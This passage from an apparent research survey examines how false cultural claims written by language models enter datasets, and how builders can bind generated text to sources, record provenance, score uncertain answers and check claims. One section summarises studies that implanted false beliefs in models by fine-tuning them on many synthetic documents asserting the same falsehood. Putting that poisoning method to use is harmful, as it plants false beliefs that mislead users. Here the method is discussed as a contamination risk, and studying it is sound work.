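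Translation can add errors to an article that was correct in its original language. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes translations with swapped sources and new, unsourced sentences. In response, Wikipedia editors restricted some of the paid translators responsible. Wikipedia introduced a general prohibition on creating content with language models in March 2026, according to a later version of the cleanup project's page quoted in Feedbagel's *Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup*.

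Small-language editions of Wikipedia have fewer people to catch such errors. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that Kenneth Wehr, a German enthusiast, took charge of the Greenlandic edition and began by deleting almost everything in it. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated to the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

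Wikimedia's language committee eventually agreed to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. A committee member noted in the explanation, reproduced in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, that the language has about 60,000 speakers but that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Machine translators had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. This mainly damages the language, and bad grammar isn't a false claim about history. But a developer with little other Greenlandic text would have few ways to notice either problem, and a model trained on those pages could produce similar nonsense.

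A hoax shows how quickly chatbots can pick up a claim from the web. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes an experiment by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg. In early 2024, she and her team posted two blog entries and two preprints about "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by screens. They included obvious clues that it was fake, such as funding from the "Galactic Triad" and a statement that the entire paper was made up.

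In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions about eyelid colour that didn't mention bixonimania. Scientists also cited the preprints, presumably without reading them.

Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so chatbots that repeated the planted claim within weeks or a few months of the posts probably found it through live web search. The experiment therefore does not show that they learned it in training. Deleting the page may be enough to correct a chatbot that finds a false claim by searching, but a model that has learned the claim may keep repeating it after the page is gone. Bixonimania was also a distinctive new word with almost no competing pages, whereas a wrong date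 for a well-known painting would have to compete with many pages that give the right one.

### Generated text in museums

Errors in museum labels would do more damage, because dataset builders and fact-checkers both use museum text to decide what is true. If a museum published a model-written label with a false date, a model that repeated the date would appear to have a reliable source.

There is little evidence that museums and galleries are publishing false model-written text. In *Dear Art World, We Can Tell When You’re Using AI*, Di Liscia (2026) calls the growing pervasiveness of generated writing in museums, galleries and art fairs "undeniable". The article is an opinion piece in the art magazine *Hyperallergic*, where she is an editor. Its main example is a press release from a respected Manhattan institution that a friend considered obviously AI-drafted. It mentions wall labels only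 in a sample paragraph that she asked Claude to write. An experienced editor's impression is some evidence, but she doesn't identify a false label, and many generated press releases may be accurate.

Museums also have strong reasons to keep their catalogue records separate from publicity. An error in a press release matters less to a dataset builder who takes dates and makers only from the catalogue. Claims about symbolism are harder to separate from publicity because they are more likely to appear in exhibition text than in a catalogue field.

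### Estimating contamination against an earlier baseline

Measuring how much false text language models have added to a body of writing is difficult because people made mistakes before the models existed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, addressed this problem for scientific citations by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for works that don't exist.

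The researchers searched for each cited title in two large databases and found a match for 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic material and repair badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, and searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles. Some real works still had no match because of misprints or gaps in the databases. The share of titles still unmatched was roughly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and rose sharply afterwards. The researchers treated the earlier rate as the normal level of error and the increase above it as their estimate of hallucinated citations.

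By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on the preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science papers. Extending the trend to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 invented citations in 2025 across the four collections. The method can't identify which unmatched references a model invented, and other changes after 2022 could have contributed. But the rates were higher in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which makes language models the most likely cause.

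Most of the affected papers had only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% unmatched references grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1 points. Developers who clean training data by discarding whole documents would keep a mostly sound paper along with its one invented reference.

Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there after review. A growing number of nonexistent works now have Google Scholar entries because other papers cite them. Someone who searches for such a title will find it, just as someone checking a false museum claim may find it on a page copied from the same source.

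The invented references also tended to name prominent researchers. When the names matched real researchers, those people had 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. Models might similarly credit an obscure painter's work to a famous one, in which case contamination would make famous artists appear too often as well as adding random mistakes.

Researchers could apply the same method to some cultural claims, such as the dates that websites give for museum objects. They could compare these dates with the museums' catalogues and measure how often the two disagreed before and after 2022. The pre-2022 rate would be the baseline and would include ordinary copying mistakes. The method would also work for makers and places, provided the catalogues were independent of the websites. It wouldn't work for symbolism, which seldom has a single catalogue entry to compare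 against.

### What a model learns from false documents

Models can absorb false claims from the text they are trained on. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), Wang, Griffin and colleagues tried to implant false facts deliberately. They had a language model write a large collection of varied documents that all treated the same false statement as true, then fine-tuned another model on the documents and questioned it in several ways. The method implanted all but the most implausible statements.

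A model might repeat a sentence without using it in any other context. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested whether an implanted fact affected answers to related questions several logical steps away, whether the model kept to it when challenged, and whether the model's internal activity resembled its activity for facts it had learned normally. Models fine-tuned on synthetic documents often passed all three tests. Putting the false fact in the prompt or editing a few of the model's weights produced shallower changes. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

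Most false cultural claims don't contradict basic facts. A model's general knowledge wouldn't rule out 1466 as the date of an Ottoman fortress, or a Delftware workshop as the maker of a vase. The experiments' results on plausibility suggest, but do not directly show, that such claims would be easy to implant.

The experiments repeated the false statement far more than an accidental error would normally be repeated. Every document supported it, and the researchers designed the collection to be convincing. One wrong label among billions of web pages may have no detectable effect. CultureVerse falls between these cases, with about ten training questions per concept, all probably written from similar introductions. Nobody has measured how many repetitions it takes to implant a false date for an obscure object, or how many correct pages would prevent it.

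### Training on the output of earlier models

Concern about training models on other models' output goes back to work on "model collapse". In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on the first one's output, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and later the text stopped making sense. Given the start of a passage about English church architecture, the ninth model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

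The collapse depended on discarding the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers normally add new text to what they already have. They worked out the difference for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. If each generation replaces the previous data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first. If each generation adds the same amount of data and keeps everything earlier, the error never exceeds

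> (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) × first error = (π²/6) × first error ≈ 1.64 × first error

Small language models behaved similarly, deteriorating when the researchers replaced the data and staying stable when they accumulated it.

This reply is convincing about general collapse, and today's models haven't collapsed, even though developers train them partly on synthetic text. It is less reassuring about particular facts, because keeping the original data protects a claim only if that data covers it. Many good pages about Monet will remain, but an obscure scroll may have no page until a model writes one. The errors in the regression are also random, so they partly cancel as data accumulates, while mistakes that many models share don't.

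### A simple model of reuse

A short calculation shows how false claims could build up when each new dataset reuses part of an earlier one. Let *p*(*t*) be the share of false claims in dataset *t*. Then

> p(t+1) = b + g(1 − r)p(t)

Here *b* is the share of the next dataset that consists of new false claims, *g* is the share of its claims that come from the previous dataset, and *r* is the share of reused false claims that checkers find and replace with correct ones. If these numbers stay the same, *p* settles at the level where *p*(*t*+1) equals *p*(*t*):

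> p* = b / (1 − g(1 − r))

The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for cultural datasets.

| New errors (*b*) | Reuse (*g*) | Removal (*r*) | Long-run share of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 50% | 100% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 50% | 50% | 3.3% |

With the values in the top row and no errors at the start, the share goes from 5% to 6.25% to 6.6%, and then barely changes. With these values, halving the new errors lowers the share more than catching every old one. Better checking of reused claims would matter more if builders reused more of each dataset.

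Half of each dataset is new in these examples, so if new errors make up 5% of the dataset, one new claim in ten is false. If no errors are removed, the share of false claims in the whole dataset also approaches one in ten over time. Copying alone therefore preserves the error rate of new text but doesn't raise it.

The share could rise further if false training data made the next author model worse. Suppose each percentage point of false claims in one dataset adds *c* points of new errors to the next. The long-run share becomes *b*/(1 − *g*(1 − *r*) − *c*). With *c* = 0.25 and the other values from the top row, it is 10% instead of 6.7%. If *g*(1 − *r*) + *c* reached 1, the share would keep growing until the formula no longer applied. The most important unknown is *c*, which is probably larger for obscure subjects, where a model has little else to learn from.

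### Following one claim

Researchers have shown that models write false background text, that model builders train on text that people have not fully checked, and that training on enough false documents can change what a model says. They have also shown that invented claims can survive review and that chatbots can repeat a claim planted on the web. But each result comes from a different subject, and none of these studies traced a single cultural claim from the model that wrote it, through a dataset and a later model, into a second dataset. How often this happens by accident is unknown.

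An experiment could trace a false claim from one model's text into a later model and the data that the later model writes. A researcher could have a model describe some poorly documented objects, have specialists find a false claim such as a wrong date, and prepare a second version of the text with only that claim corrected. After training one copy of another model on each version, the researcher would ask both copies about the object in new wordings and have them write labels for another dataset. The copy trained on the corrected text is essential, because a model that has never seen the false claim might still guess it for the same reasons the first model did.

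## Binding generated text to sources and recording where claims came from

False claims are easier to prevent and to trace if the author model has to work from a document and note which part supports each sentence. In source-bound generation, the model may state only what a supplied document says, whereas in free generation it gets a name or an image and fills in the rest from its training.

### From a record to a sentence

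The builder starts by giving the model the full record of one object, including its doubts. For *Wintry plum*, the Metropolitan Museum's scroll by Ni Jing, that includes the question mark after the painter's dates and the period "Yuan or Ming", since a model can't preserve a doubt it never received. The prompt allows only statements that the record supports and requires a pointer after each one, such as a field name or the exact words of a passage. If a field is empty, the model leaves it empty. A label written under these rules might be:

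> *Ni Jing painted this plum under the Yuan or Ming dynasty (artist and period fields). The painter is otherwise unknown (museum's text). The museum describes the plum as a symbol of survival, rejuvenation and longevity (museum's text).*

A program can check that any quoted words occur in the record. Deciding whether they support the sentence takes a person or another model.

*CHICO* (de Oliveira and Costa, 2026) prepared 60,397 records for this kind of writing from Europeana, a portal to European collections. Each record has catalogue fields, images and, where available, notes about the people, places, periods and concepts it mentions. A program ranks the notes by relevance and removes any that repeat the catalogue fields. If no suitable note remains, the slot for a note stays empty. The notes allow richer text, but they aren't about the object itself. A note on plum blossom could support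 a sentence about the flower's meaning in Chinese art, but not one about what Ni Jing meant by the flower.

De Oliveira and Costa leave the institution's own description out of the model's input and keep it for comparison. They don't treat it as ground truth, because it is often missing and may include information that nothing else in the record confirms. That makes sense for testing whether a model stays within its evidence. A builder who wants accurate background text would do better to give the model the description and attribute claims to it, since it may be the only text by someone who has studied the object.

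### How much a source helps

*Speaking images. A novel framework for the automated self-description of artworks* (2025) uses 15 images to compare prompts with and without a record of the work's title, artist and year. Given only the image, a Llama model tended to guess the painter, and when it didn't seem to recognise the work, it "tends to create a story". Both prompts asked for a speech by a figure in the picture, which invites invention, so this is weak evidence about museum labels.

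*CANVAS* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a well-known artwork and describe it from memory. The details it adds may well be true, but they have no source that a checker can look up.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on several kinds of factual task. When answers had to be based on a supplied document, the best model scored 74.2%. Companies have since released newer models, but this score suggests that instructing a model to stick to a document wasn't enough by itself.

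Models with broad knowledge weren't necessarily good at writing from sources either. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on questions from memory and 36.2% with a document, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% from memory and 62.1% with a document. Builders should therefore test a model on the source-bound task before choosing it as an author.

Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, had similar trouble in a pilot that sent a model the information and images for one object at a time. According to Te Papa's *Gen AI collection descriptions* (2025), 20% of the descriptions had false information that needed correcting or details that needed checking against the database. Te Papa's *Unlocking collections* adds that the model sometimes invented handles when an object was photographed only from above, so the supplied evidence has to cover whatever the text will describe.

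A prompt can also undo the binding by asking for interpretation. In *Polytropos*, Jiang and colleagues limited models to the supplied evidence but also required them to interpret it. A builder who wants both should have the model put its inferences in a separate field.

### Questions made from retrieved articles

A builder can have a program find the source. *CultureSynth* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to make 19,360 question-and-answer pairs in seven languages. The program took a cultural keyword, translated it and retrieved pages from sources such as Wikipedia in English and the target language. A model rejected pages that were off-topic or had no cultural content. It then extracted up to three points from each remaining page, wrote a question about each point and answered the question with the point provided as context.

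Two native speakers per language checked 120 question-answer pairs each. On average, they judged 95.8% of the questions clear and about 84% culturally relevant, and gave 98.8% of the answers at least four points out of five. The share judged relevant ranged from 67% in Korean to 95% in Spanish. The annotators sometimes applied the criteria differently. In Arabic, one judged 85.8% of the questions clear and the other accepted all of them.

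The encouraging 98.8% figure measures only agreement with Wikipedia, because the annotators judged the answers against it. The figure also has little bearing on dates and makers, because the extraction prompts told the model to leave out historical points.

Some of the material had no source. If a page didn't cover other countries, Zhang and colleagues prompted the model to explain how the United States differs "based on your knowledge". In the answer prompt, they asked it to follow the extracted point closely but also to be as detailed as possible, which encourages additions. They could have closed these gaps by requiring a quoted passage for every statement and dropping any contrast that lacked one.

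### An audit of 200 questions

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) also uses Wikipedia as the source for its benchmark, CulturalBind, which covers 1,090 concepts such as dishes, instruments and festivals. GPT-5.2 used the concepts' pages to write 5,298 questions on background and 5,321 on appearance.

The researchers checked 200 pairs, 20 from each of ten categories. They asked whether each question had a single correct answer and whether the Wikipedia text supported the answer given.

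| Questions | Clear | Answer faithful to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 89.3% | 94.6% |
| Appearance | 90.5% | 96.5% |

If these rates held throughout, about 470 of the 10,619 answers would be unfaithful. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and weighted rare and common categories equally.

Most of the unfaithful answers were incomplete. In one, the reference answer was "coconut" where the article had "lentils and coconut". Nikandrou and colleagues counted this as an error, but a checker who asked only whether the article mentioned coconut would have passed it. A model that answered "lentils" could then lose credit for an answer the article supports. Checkers therefore need to check that the answer is complete as well as supported by the source. They would then also notice a missing qualifier, such as "some historians", or a missing question mark.

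### When the source is wrong

A sentence can match its source exactly and still be false. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) gives an example from European law. The French text of a directive, as first published, required certain records to be kept for at least one year. An official correction changed this to two years. A model that cited the original text would misstate the law, and a reader who checked the citation would find the same error.

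Museum records have similar faults, like the Berlin Museum's "Salome". The review at Te Papa exposed inconsistencies in the museum's data, which staff then corrected. Jiang and colleagues note in *Pothen* that catalogues may also contain uncertain attributions and outdated terms. Pointers don't remove such errors, but they let a builder who learns of one find every sentence that depends on it, provided the pointers are stored with the dataset.

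### A provenance record

A provenance record, kept with each claim, identifies who or what produced the claim, the source used, and who checked it. Records work better for single claims than for whole captions, because one caption can contain a correct date and an invented symbol. Four statuses cover most cases. A claim is supported if a source backs it, disputed if sources conflict, and unsupported if the sources provided don't back it. Information is unrecorded if someone searched for it and didn't find it.

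The table below has one example of each. The disputed claim concerns the plum-blossom scroll signed "Yansou", and the others concern *Wintry plum*. The museum information is real, but the author model's output, the checkers and the dates are invented.

| | Supported | Disputed | Unsupported | Unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The plum symbolises survival, rejuvenation and longevity | Wang Yansou of the Northern Song painted the scroll | Ni Jing painted the scroll in 1365 | Ni Jing's birthplace |
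| **Kind** | Interpretive | Record | Record | Record |
| **Author** | Museum | Seventeenth-century owner | Author model | None; the model left the field empty |
| **Source passage** | Museum's text for *Wintry plum* | Owner's label and jade pin name him; the 1744 wrapper has only "an artist of the Song dynasty" | None; the museum gives the period as Yuan or Ming | Museum's text, which calls the painter otherwise unknown |
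| **Checker** | Dataset editor | Two historians of Chinese painting | Dataset editor | Historian of Chinese painting |
| **Date checked** | 1 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. In *Polytropos*, a model wrote that a Japanese print of goldfish in a glass bottle "may suggest" Western influence. Jiang and colleagues found nothing in their notes on the print to support this, but were careful not to call it wrong. The word "may" made the sentence more cautious but didn't give it a source. An empty catalogue field isn't enough to justify the label "unrecorded" either, so the record should list where the checker looked.

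Classifying a claim also takes some thought. Another model described the writing on a Japanese print as "in gold". The photograph shows only that the writing is yellow, so documents or a conservator would be needed to establish whether the material is gold, even though the claim looks like a visible one.

The author field helps keep readers from mistaking generated text for a curator's. Norway's National Museum (Nasjonalmuseet) similarly treats generated descriptions as machine-produced, as a supplement to existing metadata and as a starting point for review, according to its *Responsible use of AI in the collection*.

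When a builder turns a claim into a question, the question should keep the claim's identifier. Someone who doubts an answer can then look up its source, and a builder who changes a claim's status can find all the questions made from that claim.

### Scoring unknown and disputed answers

The statuses can also improve scoring. In *Polytropos*, Jiang and colleagues gave "unknown" no points, which was reasonable because every object had a recorded culture. When no answer is recorded, "unknown" should earn full credit, much as *Pothen* gave full credit for an uncertain answer when the museum field was empty.

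A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing on the other questions. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *w* points, and "unknown" earns one point if the answer is unrecorded and none otherwise. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, and *r* is the chance that no answer is on record, a definite answer has the higher expected score when

> p > (w + r) / (1 + w)

With *w* = 1 and *r* = 0.2, the model should answer only if it is more than 60% sure. Without a penalty, it should answer if it is more than 20% sure. Builders should report results for recorded and unrecorded questions separately, because a model that always wrote "unknown" would still score 20% if a fifth of the answers were unrecorded.

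A disputed question can have several acceptable answers, provided that each one names its source. For the question "Who painted this scroll?", the key for the Yansou scroll could be:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Wang Yansou of the Northern Song, according to a seventeenth-century owner | 1 |
| An artist of the Song dynasty, according to the cataloguers of 1744 | 1 |
| The painter signed as "Yansou", but the identification is disputed | 1 |
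| Wang Yansou, with no source or mention of doubt | 0.5 |
| Wang Mian | −1 |

The half point is a judgement call, and a stricter builder might give nothing for presenting a disputed attribution as fact.

Grading longer answers requires a list of facts instead of a single reference text. For their image questions, Cheng and colleagues had people list essential and non-essential facts. An answer passed only if it covered all the essential facts and did not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's name was written in white instead of black. For a disputed attribution, the fact that a dispute exists could be essential and the individual theories non-essential.

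Adding correct answers to a key can leave old mistakes in place, so a builder who adds "Judith" should also remove the incorrect "Salome". When the auditors of ImageNet-Hard added corrected labels to the original ones, models still got credit for matching original labels that were wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* therefore also reports scores from a stricter method, which accepted only labels for things the auditors had found in the picture. On the benchmark's ImageNet photographs, 26% of the best model's original errors were counted as correct under this method, and 13% of its originally correct answers were counted as errors.

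### Correcting a dataset after release

Builders will still find errors after others have started using a dataset. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a documentation standard in which builders state in advance whether there is a list of errors, how they will announce updates and whether they will keep older versions available.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons to AI agents. Its builders keep the published version unchanged, issue a new release when they correct a label, and ask that every reported result name the release it used. Version notes would have helped readers of TimeTravel understand its changed BLEU scores.

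*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected edition of a benchmark of questions about long documents, is an example of a public error list. The release includes the original file and a record of each correction, so anyone can check the changes against the original. It also documents about 95 entries where a capable system disagreed with the answer key, but the reviewers left the answers unchanged because they couldn't prove the key wrong. The reviewers mainly checked questions that one system had answered confidently but incorrectly, according to the key, so the overall error rate remains unknown.

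Someone also has to decide which corrections to accept. For a test of word meanings, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used models to flag doubtful labels and independent experts to settle them by a two-of-three rule fixed beforehand. Expert review suits cultural questions better than a vote among models, which may all make the same mistake. People other than a benchmark's original builder can lead the corrections. According to Google DeepMind, its researchers and colleagues at Google Research released SimpleQA Verified to address wrong labels and other problems in OpenAI's SimpleQA.

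Rescoring earlier results is easy if the builder has saved the models' answers and only the answer key has changed. If the wording of a question has changed, as in the repaired version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the models have to answer it again, and some older models may no longer be available.

Corrections are less likely to reach people who have trained on the data. Gracia searched a legal training dataset for 2,082 passages that the European Union had officially corrected, and found 1,989 of them (95.5%) still uncorrected. Gracia also searched the web and found copies of at least 124 corrected errors, 91% of them outside EU websites. An AI model did nearly all the reading for this study, and several of the study's quality checks failed. The main finding is still plausible, because a collector who copies a document once won't receive later corrections. Dataset builders could reduce the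 problem by notifying known users and publishing machine-readable corrections.

Labels help models too, at least in a prompt. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version had its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected one 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made the task easy, and the experiment didn't test their effect in training data. Still, the result is a good reason to keep a status and a date with each claim.

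A developer who receives a notice can remove the false text before the next training run, but repairing a finished model is harder. Nikandrou and colleagues tested knowledge editing, which changes what a model knows about one subject without full retraining. Most methods could teach a model to name a dish or an instrument in a given photograph, with success rates of 84% to 100%. But the models then answered only 7% to 28% of related questions correctly, and for most of those questions the edit made no difference. Performance also fell sharply after 50 edits in a row. The evidence is indirect because these edits added missing knowledge rather than removing false claims, but it suggests developers shouldn't rely on patching errors one by one.

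### Thinner text and uneven archives

Text bound to its sources is often short because many source records are short. *A Three-stage Neuro-symbolic Recommendation Pipeline for Cultural Heritage Knowledge Graphs* (2026) cites a set of 258,494 heritage records with only 61,169 different titles and 11 different descriptions. A model bound to such records would write nearly the same label for thousands of objects.

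Retrieving more documents can help. In *ArtSeek* (2025), a system that looks up texts about artworks, retrieval supplied the fact that a doe is the standard attribute of Saint Giles, which the image alone couldn't provide. In a less successful case, retrieval made the answer more hedged without identifying anything. Readers may find hedged text dull, and a builder who rewards length or fluency will push the author model back towards inventing details.

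The choice of sources also determines which cultures a dataset covers. CulturalBind has 199 concepts from Eastern Asia but only 65 from the three African regions it lists and 23 from South America. Nikandrou and colleagues link these shortages to gaps in Wikipedia and Wikidata, its companion database. De Oliveira and Costa needed records with open licences and working image links. This requirement favoured some institutions over others, and natural-history specimens became the largest group in their collection.

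Even a full record reflects the person who wrote it. Cradled in Caricature, a historian's blog, describes a project on how the style and assumptions of one major art catalogue carried over into later uses of its data. A model that follows such a catalogue closely will repeat its assumptions along with its facts. Naming the cataloguer and the date in the provenance record at least lets readers see who wrote the account and when.

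For a poorly documented tradition, source-bound generation may mark many fields "unrecorded". Some of the missing information may exist in languages the builder didn't search, or only in the memory of people who make and use the objects. Free generation would hide these gaps by producing a full paragraph for every object. The fields marked "unrecorded" show the builder where to look for people who know more.

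## Checking claims with retrieval and model judges

Even a model that works from a document can add details that the document doesn't contain, so builders also need to check the finished text. They can search for evidence on each claim or ask a model judge to identify errors in the text. Searching for evidence takes longer, but it provides a source that others can consult.

### Claim-by-claim checking

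A program can check a caption in five steps:

1. Split the text into single claims, each of which makes sense on its own.
2. Sort them into visible, record and interpretive claims.
3. Retrieve evidence: the image for visible claims, catalogues and reference works for record claims, and scholarship for interpretive claims.
4. Give each claim a verdict of supported, contradicted or not found. A claim counts as contradicted only if a source gives information that is incompatible with it.
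5. Send every claim that isn't clearly supported to a person, along with the evidence.

The method goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people, split the answers into "atomic facts" with one piece of information each, and had annotators compare these with English Wikipedia. For each biography,

> FActScore = number of supported facts / number of all facts

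A model's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, ranging from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. About 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so judging whole sentences would often have been misleading.

Min and colleagues also automated the procedure, and its average scores came within 2% of the human averages. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but someone cleaning a dataset needs the individual verdicts to be right.

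Using the score means assuming that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions suit biographies fairly well, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps them. All three fit cultural text less well. People can disagree about whether a label that mentions "survival" supports "endurance", naming the wrong painter is a worse error than miscounting the blossoms, and the records of the scroll signed "Yansou" contradict one another.

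SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) searches the web instead of one fixed source. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it combines GPT-3.5 with Google Search. The model rewrites each fact so that it stands alone, drops irrelevant ones, writes search queries and gives a verdict. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking a single claim this way can take 13 calls to the model and the search engine.

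Later systems improved different steps. VeriScore extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable, which saves effort but could drop a claim about symbolism before anyone checks it. FIRE keeps searching until it can reach a verdict. Zheng and colleagues trained small models to group related claims, search only when confidence is low and reuse what they find. Their best version averaged about 3 searches per text, compared with 107 for SAFE.

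Splitting has also become more careful. The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) requires the model to keep a negation inside the core of a fact, so that "the inscription does not mention the Song" keeps its "not". In *ElementCheck* (2026), a model takes the parts of a sentence that lack evidence and writes a new, searchable claim about the most important of them.

Splitting the same response into claims twice can still produce different lists. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses twice with VeriScore and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. A builder should therefore save the list of claims along with the verdicts.

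### Running the check on the plum-blossom caption

Suppose the museum that owns the invented plum painting names Wang Mian as the painter but records no date, first owner or interpretation. The check might give these results:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A plum branch in ink rises from the lower left, with blossoms just opening | The image | Supported |
| Wang Mian painted it | The museum's record | Supported |
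| Wang Mian painted it in 1365 | His life dates, 1287–1359 | Contradicted |
| He made it for a studio in Hangzhou | Nothing in the record or on the painting | Not found |
| The plum stands for endurance | Museum texts about other plum paintings | Supported for the motif in general |
| One bough is broken | The image | Supported |
| The broken bough mourns the Song | Nothing in the record or in writing on the painter | Not found |

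The list has seven claims instead of the original six because the caption's last sentence implies that a bough is broken. Searching for what the bough mourns makes sense only if it is broken.

The date shows why each claim has to make sense on its own. A program that searched only for "the painting dates from 1365" would find nothing against it, because the date contradicts only the claim about who painted it. The program should send both the date and the attribution to a person. If 1365 is written on the painting, the attribution to Wang Mian may be the mistake.

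The claim about mourning can't be settled this way. Wang Mian was born eight years after the Song fell, which makes the interpretation less likely but doesn't refute it, because people can mourn a dynasty they never lived under.

If a person finds no date on the painting, the builder could keep this much:

> *A gnarled plum branch in ink rises from the lower left, its blossoms just opening. The museum attributes the painting to Wang Mian. Museum texts on similar works associate the plum with survival and toughness.*

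### What each source can settle

Libraries and museums use authority files, which are lists that give each person, place or term one identity and record its other names. The best known in art are the Getty Research Institute's vocabularies, which include the Union List of Artist Names, the Thesaurus of Geographic Names and the Art & Architecture Thesaurus, which covers materials, styles and types of object. Iconclass classifies the subjects that appear in art and is most detailed for the Bible, saints and classical myth.

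| Source | What it can settle | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Museum catalogue | The museum's current attribution, date and materials for an object | Whether the attribution is right |
| Getty vocabularies | Artists' life dates and variant names, place names, standard terms | Who made a particular object |
| Iconclass | Whether a subject is an established one, and how it differs from similar subjects | Which subject a particular picture shows |
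| Wikidata | Which names and database entries refer to the same thing | Any statement without a reference that a checker can follow |
| Scholarship | What a motif meant in a period, and what the competing views are | Objects that nobody has studied |

Iconclass, for instance, lists Judith and Salome as separate subjects, but Panofsky had to compare Maffei's painting with earlier pictures to show which of them it depicted. Checking a maker's name against an authority file also won't reveal that a real maker has been assigned to the wrong object, as when GPT-4.1-mini attributed the American celery vase to a Delftware workshop.

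The choice of source also greatly affects the results. Amatya and colleagues checked claims in model-written biographies against web search results, then against each person's Wikipedia article. In the longer texts, the share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with Wikipedia. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

### Linking a picture to an entry

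A program needs an object's name to look it up, and many dataset images have no reliable name. *CAIRE* (Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues, 2026) searches with the picture instead. It converts the picture to numbers and finds the 20 closest matches in BabelNet, a multilingual knowledge base with six million entries. It then selects the match whose name best fits the picture and fetches its Wikipedia article. A vision-language model uses the picture and the article to rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant the picture is to each culture on the user's list.

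The researchers tested the system on pictures of 68 rare items and scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 41.0 out of 100 by itself, 54.8 with only the names of the 20 closest entries, and 65.5 with the article.

GPT-4o proposed the rare items and the cultures they belong to, and the researchers confirmed these against Wikipedia. Since CAIRE also takes its text from Wikipedia, an error in an article could enter both the answer key and its answers.

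A second test used 400 pictures of common subjects such as breakfast and clothing, which people in ten countries rated for relevance to their own country. The system's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.66 for photographs and 0.56 for generated images. Without retrieval, the same model reached 0.61 and 0.52. Retrieval thus helped most with rare items, for which models are also most likely to invent background.

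CAIRE measures cultural relevance and doesn't check whether claims are true. It would probably link the invented scroll to plum blossom or ink painting in general and give China a high score, whatever date the caption gave. Its linking step could still help a claim checker find the right records, as long as a person confirms the match, because a wrong match would supply real evidence about a different object.

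### Consulting sources or asking for a model's opinion

Some datasets include a "verification" step that consults no source. *CultureScore* (Rani, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether generated videos show cultures faithfully, has such a step. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 9,288 detailed yes-or-no questions for the test, such as whether a kimono's lapels wrap left over right. The researchers knew that the model could invent some of these details, so they added a question verifier.

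The verifier's prompt contains only the question and the name of the culture. The verifier must answer "yes" or "no" to whether the cultural elements are real and accurate, and give one sentence of evidence. The prompt includes no document or search results, and Rani and colleagues describe no retrieval at this step, so the evidence is more model-written background text. There is no "not found" option, so a model that lacks the relevant information has to guess.

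The verifier kept 8,811 questions and rejected 477, but these counts don't show how many false details remain. Forty-five residents of nine countries also judged a sample of the questions. They considered 84% of the questions about settings relevant, 78% of those about people's appearance and 69% of those about behaviour. A relevant question can still contain a false detail, so these figures don't measure the verifier's accuracy.

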